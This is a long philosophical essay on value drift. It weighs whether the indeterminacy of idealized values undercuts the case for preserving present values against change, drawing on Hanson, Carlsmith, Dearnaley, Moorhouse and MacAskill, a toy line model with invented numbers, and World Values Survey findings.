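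A person could look for simple principles that fit most of her past actions and intuitions. But such principles treat the rest as errors, so she has to decide which influences on her count as errors. A mother in Muncie might think she values obedience because of her church, the discipline of factory work, and one frightening afternoon when her son ran into the road. She could embrace the church's influence and dismiss the afternoon's as an error, or do the reverse.

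Hanson describes two extremes. One is to embrace every accident that ever shaped one's choices, down to the way someone worded a question. The other is to see oneself as a product of natural selection, among ideas as well as genes, and take one's core value to be winning that competition. Anything about oneself that won't help one's descendants would then be an error. Most people want something in between, but Hanson knows of no satisfactory principle for where to draw the line, and says "I'm tempted to go to one or the other extreme."

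Carlsmith's doubts in 2021 were about where reflection leads, and Hanson's are about what it should start from. Both doubts support step 3. One reader of Hanson's post replied that there is nothing here to discover. On this reader's view, someone can admit that her values are an accident of biology and history and still apply them to strange futures, just as she can decide whether to eat a piece of cake without consulting an outside standard. The reader accepts the indeterminacy but rejects step 2, as in Cohen's conservatism.

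Hanson returned to the subject with the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*. He argued that people acquire their beliefs and values quickly and carelessly, so they should be open to revising both, holding some fixed while they examine others. Callard agreed that this is possible. A woman who loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom can see that the two wishes conflict. But she can see the conflict without knowing which wish to give up, and she isn't questioning whatever value she uses to decide. If Callard is right, two people who start with the same values could revise them equally carefully and end up with different values because they held different ones fixed.

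### How abstractly to preserve a value

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased three conversations about AI and changing values that Hanson recorded in 2023. In the first, with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson argued that people do not know which of their goals are fundamental. They can't tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. He also described a ladder of abstraction. Someone might accept losing a favourite song as long as people still listened to hip hop, losing hip hop as long as there was music, or even losing music as long as people enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. It bothered Hanson that no principle determines where to stop.

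Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. She was not sure what she fundamentally cared about, but she was fairly sure she would dislike a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew.

The structure of Hanson's ladder supports her. If the song survives, so does hip hop, and if hip hop survives, so does music. A future that has lost the most general item on the ladder has therefore lost all of them, so it fails whichever level a person chooses. She is unsure whether to mind the end of hip hop because she doesn't know the right level of abstraction, but that gives her no reason to be unsure about the ledger.

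Hanson could answer that the ladder has no top. Above things like music one could put complexity of any kind, and above that anything that persists. Someone who valued anything that persists could not object to any product of natural selection. But Hanson doesn't seem to go that far. By Lantz's account, he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he cared little whether the future shared all his cultural values. He did want it to be large and full of creatures about as happy as most humans have been, or who find their lives about as meaningful. So he and Grace both reject some futures, and much of their disagreement is about how likely those futures are.

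### Natural selection as a standard

Hanson leans towards identifying with natural selection because he finds his other extreme, embracing every accident, harder to accept. He applies this to AI in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He counts whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and her descendants as "genes", and he thinks most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. By this definition, AI systems that inherit our jokes, laws and markets would be our descendants, and selection does not favour creatures who side with their own generation against later ones. He compares opposing such descendants to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people in space will one day outnumber those who stayed.

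Lantz reports that Hanson, in his conversation with Mowshowitz, divided loyalties by whether they help a lineage last. Favouring one's family or region tends to spread one's genes or ideas, but favouring one's own generation over later ones does not, because it cannot build up over time. Hanson thinks someone who is unsure what she wants has some reason to endorse the loyalties that evolutionary theory would predict, and less reason to endorse the others.

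The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the third conversation that he could decide which loyalties to have only by moral reasoning, not from any fact about evolution. This seems right. Selection gave men desires that used to produce children, but Bostrom's example of the sperm bank suggests that few men regard having the most descendants as their real aim. A reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* made the same point with a choice between two futures. In one, our descendants are mindless rodents whom fond aliens carry across the galaxy. In the other, they are intelligent but few, and confined to Earth. The rodents are more successful in evolutionary terms, but most people would prefer the second future. Once someone says which traits she wants her descendants to have, she must again decide how abstractly to describe those traits.

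Some drift is bad by Hanson's standard too, such as a change in values that keeps a population from surviving. According to the programme notes for The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilizations robust, and that without a radical change of course our world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. He uses the lack of a principle to set aside other people's standards, and then proposes one of his own. But if no principle singles out one reading of our values, that lack also undercuts his own reading, on which we mainly want to win at natural selection.

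### Whether any generation has chosen the future

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, questioned the common worry that humanity might lose control of its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemics would follow. As long as competition is strong or drift is substantial, he wrote, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He acknowledged that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence.

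If he is right, earlier generations had no power over drift, so people who resist it now would be trying to do something new. Hanson thinks this would take a dangerous amount of central control. But Garfinkel separates whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. Hunter-gatherers had no say in the rise of farming, and it may still have been bad by their values. He thinks the results of AI could be much worse by our values than farming was by theirs.

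He also doubts that changes in values drive most long-run change. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC. Many changes in attitude seem to have followed from changes in how people lived. One reader replied that vegetarianism has for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can matter and last, but still thought technology mattered more over long periods. On his view, a campaign to preserve values by teaching them would not address the main cause of drift.

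One of the more precise worries he offers in place of "losing control" is that humanity may soon have, and miss, a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. He notes that missing the chance would be bad only if the people who had it would choose something better than what would happen anyway. Indeterminacy makes that condition harder to meet. If the future they would choose is better on some admissible idealizations and worse on others, there is no fact about whether missing the chance would be bad.

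### Carlsmith on the Greeks

In January 2024 Carlsmith replied to Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He points out that if Hanson is right, and human values left alone would change until later people built a world worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to control it more. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to that unease.

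Hanson can appeal to the ancient Greeks, who did not fix our values. But Carlsmith asks what the Greeks would think of our values on reflection, not whether we are glad they didn't fix them. If reasoning had as little to do with later changes in values as Hanson believes, the Greeks would probably dislike our values even after reflecting. If we follow their example and leave later values alone, we should expect a future that we would dislike on reflection too, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

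By Lantz's account, Hanson listed changes that the ancients would regret, such as neglecting their gods, talking back to elders and putting romance before family. Mowshowitz disputed this premise. He replied that much ancient worship was practical, so someone who prayed to Apollo for results would stop minding the neglect once he saw that prayer was unnecessary. Aaronson supposed that Plato might be disoriented at first but find our world ordinary after ten years in it. But Plato could get used to our world without endorsing it on reflection, and those ten years might change his values instead of revealing them.

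Carlsmith's test also assumes that the Greeks had a definite reflective view, which his 2021 essay gives reasons to doubt. Two idealizations of Aristotle might disagree about slavery. In one, he spends years talking to freed slaves who have become successful bankers, and gives up the idea that some people are slaves by nature. In the other, he first becomes convinced that an orderly household matters more than anyone's liberty, and interprets what he later learns in that light. If both idealizations are admissible, there is no fact about whether Aristotle would be glad, on reflection, that later people abolished slavery. An enslaved Athenian would probably have been glad without any idealization, so the answer also depends on which Greeks we consider.

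Indeterminacy would partly rescue Hanson's argument. If it is indeterminate what the Greeks would think on reflection, they made no clear mistake by leaving our values alone. But they would have made no clear mistake by interfering either, so their example would give us no guidance.

### What strict fragility implies about other people

Carlsmith's next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, examines the idea that value is fragile. Suppose a powerful agent pursues a standard slightly different from ours, though the two agree about most of the options people ordinarily meet. The agent searches a vastly larger set of options for the best by its own standard, and the one it finds may be no better by ours than one picked at random. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander about the San Francisco area's railway. A passenger can take any line from Balboa Park to West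 Oakland, but after that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

This reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with a life of pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky gave as an example of a future that had lost nearly all its value. If they would still think so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are as dangerous as an AI system that wants only paperclips.

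The argument also applies to one person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might slightly change what a woman cares about, without any reasoning on her part. If small differences in values ruin everything, she should fear her own later self and conclude that the future is safe only if she takes charge of it immediately. Carlsmith describes this view to show where some assumptions behind the fear of AI would lead if left unqualified. Neither he nor Yudkowsky holds it.

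Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a similar complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On his summary, they argue that training an AI system tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that states with any value are rare, so the future it creates will probably contain little value. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants whom training or selection had changed, including human ones. A committed opponent of drift could accept that result, as Carlsmith's first essay suggests. Such an opponent would find it harder to answer Hanson's other doubts. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that a mind's training does help predict what it will later want, and that people could keep influencing their successors for a long time.

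Two readers disagreed about how much one can predict. Falk Lieder argued that the human liking for sucralose was foreseeable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a rough detector will respond to a close imitation. Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone could have foreseen chess, monasticism or poetry in this way. If Grunewald is right, we may be unable to tell in advance which kinds of drift would be disastrous, even if our idealizations would agree about them afterwards.

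Carlsmith mentions several ways to soften the conclusion about human beings. Their values might converge on reflection, or their selfish wants might be easy to satisfy, leaving most resources for wider concerns, though he notes the same might be true of AI systems. He puts more weight on the fact that people have never had to rely on identical values. They live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others prevent anyone from remaking the world alone. He adds that spreading power is not enough if everyone powerful is indifferent to us. A reader pointed out that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and few of us think it bad for that reason. The comparison helps only as long as the newcomers share our laws and culture to some extent.

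### Three idealizations and three futures

One reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post about the conversation with Grace, stated the sceptical inference sarcastically, saying that since nobody can make our values permanent or give an objective basis for preferring them, we should be fairly relaxed about machines killing us in the next decade. The reader's reply was that even if humanity's values can change, that is no argument against the values people hold now. Another reader defended a narrower inference, that people don't know their values well enough to apply them to very unfamiliar circumstances and so have little in particular to object to in some amount of drift. This reader still hoped that people would learn to judge directions of drift before allowing much of it.

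Invented scores for three futures can show how far the inference reaches. In this example, A, B and C are the only admissible idealizations of present people. A gives most weight to existing ways of life, B to independent judgement, and C to how contented people are. In the first future, people keep their present values. In the second, values drift about as far as they did in Muncie. The third is a version of Bostrom's future of drab labour.

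| Future | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept values | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Near drift | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Far drift | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Kept values rank above near drift on idealization A, below it on B, and equal to it on C. The sceptic is therefore right that there is no fact about which of these two futures is better. But far drift ranks below both on all three idealizations, so preventing it would be determinately better than allowing it, even though nothing picks out A, B or C as correct. The indeterminacy between kept values and near drift therefore doesn't show that present people lack grounds for resisting every kind of drift.

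According to Lantz, Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilization that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, though he does not share them. This may be an example of near drift. He attributed his acceptance to something that biological humans have in common, so he offered no such reassurance about a future of AI systems with unfamiliar values.

The result depends heavily on far drift's score under C, the last in the table. That score is 0 because the workers are miserable. Suppose that selection has instead made them love their work, and the score rises to 7. Far drift still scores only 1 under A and 2 under B, since it has destroyed existing ways of life and leaves no room for independent judgement. But it now ranks above both of the other futures under C, so neither is determinately better than it. The sceptic's conclusion therefore returns, even though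 only one of the three idealizations favours far drift.

A comparison is determinate only if all admissible idealizations agree on it, so admitting another can remove determinate comparisons but never add any. A sceptic therefore benefits from admitting more idealizations, and a defender of preservation from admitting fewer. As with Carlsmith's brick-eaters, the defender could exclude C only if the process that produced it was faulty, for example because it left out some of the facts about the workers' lives. C's satisfaction with contented drudgery would not be enough, since some thoughtful people do hold views like C's.

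Far drift has the lowest average score whether its original score or its new one is used. It averages 1 with the original and 3.3 with the new one, while kept values and near drift both average about 6.3. But averaging treats the three idealizations as equally important and measures them on a common scale, and no fact supports either assumption. Someone could choose to count the idealizations equally, as Pettigrew lets Aneri choose how to weight her past and future selves. That choice might be reasonable, but another person could give C nine-tenths of the weight, and far drift, with its new score, would then score higher than kept values.

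The table also assumes that value is not strictly fragile. If it were, a future built to suit A might score 9, 0 and 0, and far drift might score 0 on all three. Preservation would then be better than drift on A but no better on B or C. So a defender who argues that drift is dangerous because value is fragile must also accept that preserving values is less likely to satisfy more than one idealization.

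### Whether descendants have a better claim

Where the idealizations disagree, as they do about kept values and near drift, preservation has no privileged claim over descendant values, according to step 5. It doesn't follow that our descendants' values should prevail, because the arguments of Velleman, Sobel and Carlsmith would apply to people in the year 2500 just as they apply to us. Those people would also learn things in some accidental order and might also reach different endpoints through reflection. So if indeterminacy disqualifies our values as a standard, it disqualifies theirs too. Some idealizations of our descendants might even wish that we had kept more of the old ways.

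The descendants' claim is weaker in that present people at least have attitudes from which an idealization can start, whereas what later people will want depends partly on what we do now. It is stronger in that the descendants will live in the future in question, and on theories like Railton's, what is good for them depends on their own informed desires. But A, B and C can each take the descendants' welfare into account, and it doesn't follow that the descendants should have the deciding vote.

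Hanson also makes an argument from fairness that does not depend on whose values are better. According to Lantz, Hanson asked Grace why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, just as we choose for ourselves and parents partly let their children choose. He compared controlling our descendants to letting computer designers in 1960 decide what all later computers could be like. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett extends the idea to AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He expects such systems to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, so he would grant them some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values.

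This is a separate ground for letting values change, and it would still apply if step 3 were false. A mother may be certain that her grown daughter is marrying the wrong man, and may even be right by every standard they both accept, but still have no right to stop the wedding. Indeterminacy matters only when we weigh descendants' right to choose against other considerations. Letting them choose between kept values and near drift involves no determinate loss, so even a weak right could be enough. If far drift is bad by all three idealizations, the right would have to be stronger to outweigh that.

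The comparison with children also has limits because most of our influence on distant generations helps decide who will exist, as Carlsmith argued against C. S. Lewis. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally. A right to choose for oneself would protect Bill once he existed, but it would not have required anyone to let the boulder create Sally.

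The appeal to choice has a further problem if Garfinkel is right that competition has prevented every generation so far from choosing its future. Leaving values alone may then not give our descendants the choice. In the table's last future, competition removed the workers who disliked drab labour until only those who loved it remained, and none of them chose this. Someone who thinks later people should decide what to become would have a reason to prevent that kind of drift, even if the workers were content.

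## The reply that drift shrinks the region of agreement, 2023 to 2026

Someone can oppose drift without deciding which idealization of present people's values is right. Even if no fact makes any one of them right, some futures may be acceptable under every admissible idealization. If drift takes the future outside this region of agreement, the result is unacceptable under at least one admissible idealization, and if drift goes far enough, it is unacceptable under all of them. Someone who gives this reply therefore accepts step 3 but denies step 4.

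*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of a LessWrong series on how values change and which changes are legitimate, starts from the premise that values are malleable. A reader of the series stated the reply briefly, writing that people can tolerate a very wide range of values and still say that nobody, including their descendants, should go outside it. The fuller version below is a reconstruction, and it needs an explanation of how a population could drift to values it dislikes.

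### Steps that each generation approves

Roger Dearnaley, whose posts on AI safety appear on LessWrong's *value learning* page, has given such an account. He imagines AI systems that want whatever people currently want, in a world where people can change their own wants through personalized persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering and links between brains and machines. The systems help people acquire new wants and then pursue those instead. He compares this to attaching a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and telling the car to drive wherever the vane points. The car's own movement turns the vane, so nobody can predict where the car will end up.

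Most people now might welcome the first changes. Dearnaley's example is removing the tendency to see wartime enemies as less than human. But he sees no reason to expect the changes to stop there. A majority might approve each one after reflecting on it, yet the first generation might reject the final result even after coming to understand it fully. That generation's coherent extrapolated volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, might reject it too. Dearnaley guesses that the chance of such an outcome is about 50%.

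His case complicates the definition of drift. If each generation endorses the reasoning that produces the next one's values, no drift occurs between neighbours. Drift can still occur between the first generation and the hundredth, because the first may not endorse the reasoning that later generations endorse. A grandmother may trust her daughter's judgement, and the daughter may trust her own daughter's, without the grandmother having any reason to trust her granddaughter's. Requiring each generation to approve the next change would therefore not keep future values inside the region of agreement.

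If the first generation would have found each argument on the path convincing, the path looks like one more way of reflecting, and its endpoint is arguably one of that generation's idealized values. To call the endpoint a loss, Dearnaley has to say what was wrong with the steps. He says they would be no better directed than fads or fashions, and a fashion that people approve after some thought is still unlikely to be a fair reading of their grandparents' values. This is plausible for many changes in taste, but harder to apply to a change that came from a good argument and that the first generation merely finds repellent.

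### Whether to fix ultimate values in advance

One reader thought Dearnaley had conflated two kinds of change. The reader thought it good that people change what they want as a means when they learn more about the world. But people also sometimes change what they want for its own sake, for complicated or random reasons, and the reader thought this almost always bad. On this view, new facts cannot show that an ultimate value is mistaken unless moral realism is true. The reader concluded that an AI system aligned with human values should lock in people's ultimate values immediately, and predicted that a sufficiently intelligent one would reach the same conclusion.

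Dearnaley answered that people do not treat their ultimate values as things to protect. Some pay hundreds of dollars a month for a drug that weakens their appetite, and many Christians want to become better Christians, which partly means wanting different things. The reader replied that the drug is only a means to a longer or more pleasant life, and that anyone can identify their ultimate goals by repeatedly asking why they want something until the answer is "I just want it". But the two had already disagreed about whether drinking water is an end or a means. Dearnaley thought the body treats it as an end, since dying people still ask for water, while the reader thought people drink to stop feeling thirsty.

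This disagreement is a small instance of step 3. Hanson had said that people can't tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. If there are several fair ways to sort a person's goals, fixing her ultimate values means choosing one, so the proposal assumes the determinacy that the sceptic denies. A more modest proposal would avoid that choice by fixing only what every fair sorting counts as ultimate, but nobody has shown how much that would include.

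Another reader asked why values would keep changing. If people revise them only to remove inconsistencies or adapt to new conditions, the changes should stop when those causes run out. Dearnaley pointed to fashion, which has no such stopping point. He also thinks that inherited human nature currently pulls people back from cultural extremes, and that genetic engineering would remove this restraint by letting people change that nature.

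### How far apart reflection could take us

The size of the region of agreement depends on how far admissible idealizations differ. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to expect large differences. It compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people have so far done very little moral reflection, so present agreement is like the closeness of the walkers after ten metres. They picture further reflection as at least partly a random walk.

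They also think that much present agreement is about means. Health is useful to someone who values only pleasant experience and to someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences, so both support hospitals. With much greater power to reshape lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second might consider that a poor life. Two people with such views could each list improvements in order of priority and agree on the first several, such as curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, their lists could diverge to the point where the best future on one rules out the best future on the other.

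Even people who adopt the same theory may not agree for long. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ethics as having many "free parameters", settings that a general theory leaves open. Two classical utilitarians would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. People with other theories also have to decide how to trade one good against another, and the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns. The method of reflection has free parameters too, including how much weight to give intuition over simplicity and how far a person is willing to move from their starting point. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why different people would arrive at the same settings through reflection if moral realism is false.

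Better advice would help with only part of this. With advanced AI, each person might be able to run billions of reflections, each lasting millions of simulated years. That should remove many factual mistakes and plain errors of reasoning. But it would not help people find the correct setting if there isn't one, and people might also choose AI advisers with different training and personalities.

This supports step 3 more concretely than most earlier writing does, but it also threatens the reply. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe people's views diverging widely through reflection, which leaves their idealizations with less in common. How much less depends on what "acceptable" means. If an acceptable future must achieve most of the value possible by an idealization's standards, the two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience may have no acceptable future in common. If it need only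 be free of misery and contain people who are glad to be alive, they may have many. The image of the two lists supports the second possibility, because the views agree near the top. So the reply is more plausible with a modest standard, but it then gives a reason to avoid bad futures and little guidance on which good one to choose.

Compromise could extend agreement further. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other galaxies within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted, so both could accept this future even by a demanding standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade, under the right conditions, is the most likely route to a very good future, and they consider cases where the minority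 is as small as one person in a million.

Even if values change a great deal, a few people who still hold the old ones and control some resources can trade for what they care about. That option disappears if drift removes the last of them. Dearnaley similarly says he would worry less if humanity were spreading among the stars in many directions, because each thing he would be sorry to lose might survive among some descendants. On this view, the danger is that everyone drifts the same way, and variety among descendants is a partial protection.

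### A model with values on a line

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these parts fit together. It does not estimate how fast any real values change.

Suppose values and futures both lie on a line, and an idealization accepts every future within distance 1 of itself. The admissible idealizations of present people run from −0.3 to 0.3. The one at −0.3 accepts futures from −1.3 to 0.7, and the one at 0.3 accepts futures from −0.7 to 1.3. All of them accept the futures from −0.7 to 0.7, so the region of agreement is 1.4 long.

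The idealizations disagree about futures just outside the region, between 0.7 and 1.3, and they all reject futures beyond 1.3. But if each idealization also prefers nearer futures to more distant ones, they all prefer the future at 0 to the one at 0.8, because even the idealization at 0.3 is closer to 0. They disagree about whether 0 is better than 0.4. In general, 0 is determinately better than any future more than 0.6 away, which is the same pattern as near and far drift in the earlier table of scores.

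Suppose descendants have the same spread of idealizations, centred at distance *d* from ours. Their region runs from *d* − 0.7 to *d* + 0.7. It overlaps ours by 1.4 − *d*, so the overlap disappears when *d* reaches 1.4.

If each generation takes a step of 0.1 in a random direction, steps often cancel, and the typical distance after *n* generations is 0.1 × √*n*. (Typical here means the square root of the average squared distance.) This reaches 1.4 after 196 generations, or about 5,000 years at 25 years each. At that point, roughly a third of populations would be at least that far away. A steady push of 0.02 per generation covers the same distance in 70 generations, or 1,750 years. Small changes in a consistent direction, which competition might produce, can therefore matter more than larger random ones.

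These times assume that descendants would choose a future we also accept for as long as one exists. They might instead choose the future that suits them best, at the centre of their own region. That future falls outside our region once *d* passes 0.7, after 49 generations of random steps or 35 of steady push, even though the two regions still overlap.

In the model, greater indeterminacy at the start makes the region of agreement smaller and reduces the drift needed to end any overlap with it. If present idealizations run from −*s* to *s*, the region is 2 − 2*s* long, and the corresponding region for descendants with the same spread stops overlapping it at a distance of 2 − 2*s*.

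| Present idealizations | Length of region | Generations to lose it, random steps | Generations to lose it, steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 2.0 | 400 | 100 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 1.4 | 196 | 70 |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 64 | 40 |
| −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |

As indeterminacy increases, the region of agreement shrinks and less drift is enough to lose it. A sceptic can cite the second column to argue that the case for preservation is shrinking, while a defender can cite the last two to argue that it is becoming more urgent. Once the idealizations spread beyond −1 and 1, no future is acceptable under all of them, and the reply fails because there is no agreement left to protect. So the sceptic is right if the hundred-mile walk is an accurate picture of reflection and the standard of acceptability is demanding.

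### What could keep drift within bounds

Slower change only postpones the loss. Halving the random steps to 0.05 delays it from 196 generations to 784, but the typical distance from the starting values still grows without limit. Dearnaley makes the same point about proposals to have AI systems follow an average of human values over some long period. Values stay near where they began only if something pulls them back.

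Suppose each generation first loses a tenth of its inherited distance and then takes its random step of 0.1. The typical distance settles at about 0.23, and *d* cannot exceed 1, so some shared region always remains. If each generation loses only a hundredth, the typical distance settles at about 0.71, and *d* exceeds 1.4 in about one generation in twenty.

A pull that is strong enough against random steps can be too weak against a steady push. With a push of 0.02, values settle at 0.2 under the pull of a tenth. Under the pull of a hundredth they settle at 2, well outside the region, and they leave the region after about 120 generations instead of the 70 it would take with no pull. Whether anything needs doing about drift therefore depends on how strongly human nature draws values back and how strongly economic or technological competition pushes them away, and nobody has measured either.

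Picturing values as points on a line also makes returning to the region seem too easy. A random walk along a line will eventually return to its starting point, but in three or more dimensions it may never do so. Dearnaley guesses, from a rough estimate of how much information our genes and culture contain, that the space of possible human values has around a billion dimensions. Many of these probably don't affect whether a future is acceptable, but if even a few do, a population that left the region by accident would be unlikely to return by accident.

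### Evidence from surveys

The World Values Survey, run in many countries since 1981, gives some idea of whether populations' values are moving apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to measure how much the national averages for 40 values differed in each round of the survey up to 2022. The differences grew for 27 of the 40. They grew most for values to do with tolerance and self-expression, increasing by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

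The last of these, obedience, is the value that the mothers of Muncie were asked to rank. In the first Australian survey, 39% of participants named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32% in the first Pakistani survey. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

Countries' values can also grow further apart while moving in the same direction. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. This is evidence against the idea that prosperity leads every society to the same values. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm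 suggests that wealth gives people more choice, and that they choose according to the culture they already have. He reports that within China, the difference in collectivism between rice-growing and wheat-growing areas was not statistically significant in 1990 but was by 2020, although people were leaving farming.

Most of the divergence came in the first five rounds of the survey, and little came in the last two. Changes in which countries took part do not explain it, since Jackson and Medvedev also found a rise after the 1990s in a fixed group of 33 countries. They found no significant change in that group between the 2000s and the 2010s. Despite the overall divergence, neighbouring countries have become more alike. The link between being close on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means no link. Disagreement within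 countries has risen in some and fallen in others.

Higher education might make values converge, according to a newer study. In *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, White and Muthukrishna (2026) compared the answers of 268,992 people with more and less education in 95 countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) More educated people had values closer to those of Western countries. They were significantly closer to the United States in 70% of the countries, according to *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), a summary from LSE, Muthukrishna's university. Education was not associated with greater similarity to China, Russia or India, and higher income did not have the same association with Western values.

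If education causes the difference, spreading it could bring countries' values closer together. But the study compares people at different levels of education and does not follow anyone over time. White also stresses that highly educated people around the world still differ a great deal. The two studies are compatible, since schooling may draw people in many countries towards Western values while the values of Western countries move away faster.

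All these surveys record present attitudes, but the reply is about idealized values. An Australian and a Pakistani who disagree about divorce might agree after learning more, or they might find that their disagreement goes deeper. Forty years is also less than two generations. The surveys do show that modern communications and trade have not been enough to make values converge across the world. If idealizations follow attitudes even partly, the range of admissible idealizations of "present people" may have widened since 1981. In the model, that would mean a smaller region of agreement before any long-run drift begins.

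### When drift brings agreement

Changes in values that don't come from reasoning can also reduce disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, which had practised polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure ended a disagreement between Mormons and their neighbours, although it was not an argument against polygamy.

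Suppose that descendants in the model are centred at 0.5 and their idealizations span only 0.4 to 0.6. They would accept the futures from −0.4 to 1.4, a region 1.8 long, compared with 1.4 for ours. The part they share with us would be 1.1 long, whereas descendants with our spread would share only 0.9. Their greater agreement partly makes up for their distance from us. But the shared part can never be longer than our own region, because our idealizations must also accept everything in it.

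Drift can also move the world into the region of agreement. People's present attitudes and practices may be far from anything their idealized selves would accept. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's count, factory farms slaughtered over 70 billion land animals by 2025. Suppose this is unacceptable under every admissible idealization. If cheap substitutes led people to lose their taste for meat, and their grandchildren came to find slaughter disgusting, the change would count as drift and would be an improvement under every idealization. In the model, a practice that starts at 1 and moves 0.02 towards 0 in each generation enters the region after 15 generations, whereas preserving present attitudes would have kept it out.

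Past changes are hard to sort into the two kinds. Many people regard the last two centuries as a period of moral progress, but a total utilitarian might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Other idealizations would see smaller families as a gain in freedom. The reply therefore gives a reason to resist only drift that leads out of the region, and acting on it requires knowing roughly where the region is.

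### Whose region counts

In the model, our region and our descendants' region are each 1.4 long, however far away our descendants are, and only the overlap shrinks. An observer who cared equally about every generation, and wanted each to live in a future that its own idealized values accept, could watch *d* grow from 0 to 10 without seeing any loss. Someone who describes the change as shrinkage must already care about our region or about the overlap. A sceptic can therefore object that the reply gives present people the special standing that step 5 denies them.

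The complaint is partly right. The reply shows that some comparisons are determinate by our standards, but not that our standards take precedence over others. If the people of 2500 were centred at 3, their idealizations would unanimously reject our favourite futures, just as ours reject theirs. Each generation would have determinate grounds for objecting to the other, and the model doesn't settle which objection should prevail.

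A defender could answer that the sceptic has changed the subject. The five-step argument was meant to undermine preservation by showing that "our values" refers to nothing definite. If the phrase refers to a region with vague boundaries, that challenge fails, and a person can act on her values without proving that they outrank everyone else's. The sceptic can still ask whether she may favour her own values, but that ordinary question of partiality would arise even if reflection gave each generation exactly one set of values.

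The overlap may offer a less partial reason to limit drift. A future that both generations accept doesn't require deciding which of them has priority, and such futures exist only while *d* is below 1.4. But, as with Carlsmith's Sally and Bill, keeping *d* small brings different people into existence rather than sparing people at 3 a conflict with us. The overlap is valuable to us and to those who come to exist near us, but it is hard to see why someone with no stake in either group should prefer it. The reason is stronger for generations that live at the same time, since parents and adult children have to share a world.

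If present people may protect their region, then by the same reasoning the mothers of 1924 and the ancient Greeks could have protected theirs. Very few futures would satisfy all earlier generations, and in the model none do once the centres of two generations are more than 1.4 apart. Dearnaley considers asking AI systems to consult the average values of everyone who has ever lived, but notes that this would give more weight to old prejudices and to views from before modern science. He adds that any standard strong enough to last would give the dead a veto, because powerful AI systems would have to stop later people from changing it. He is unsure whether people should accept this.

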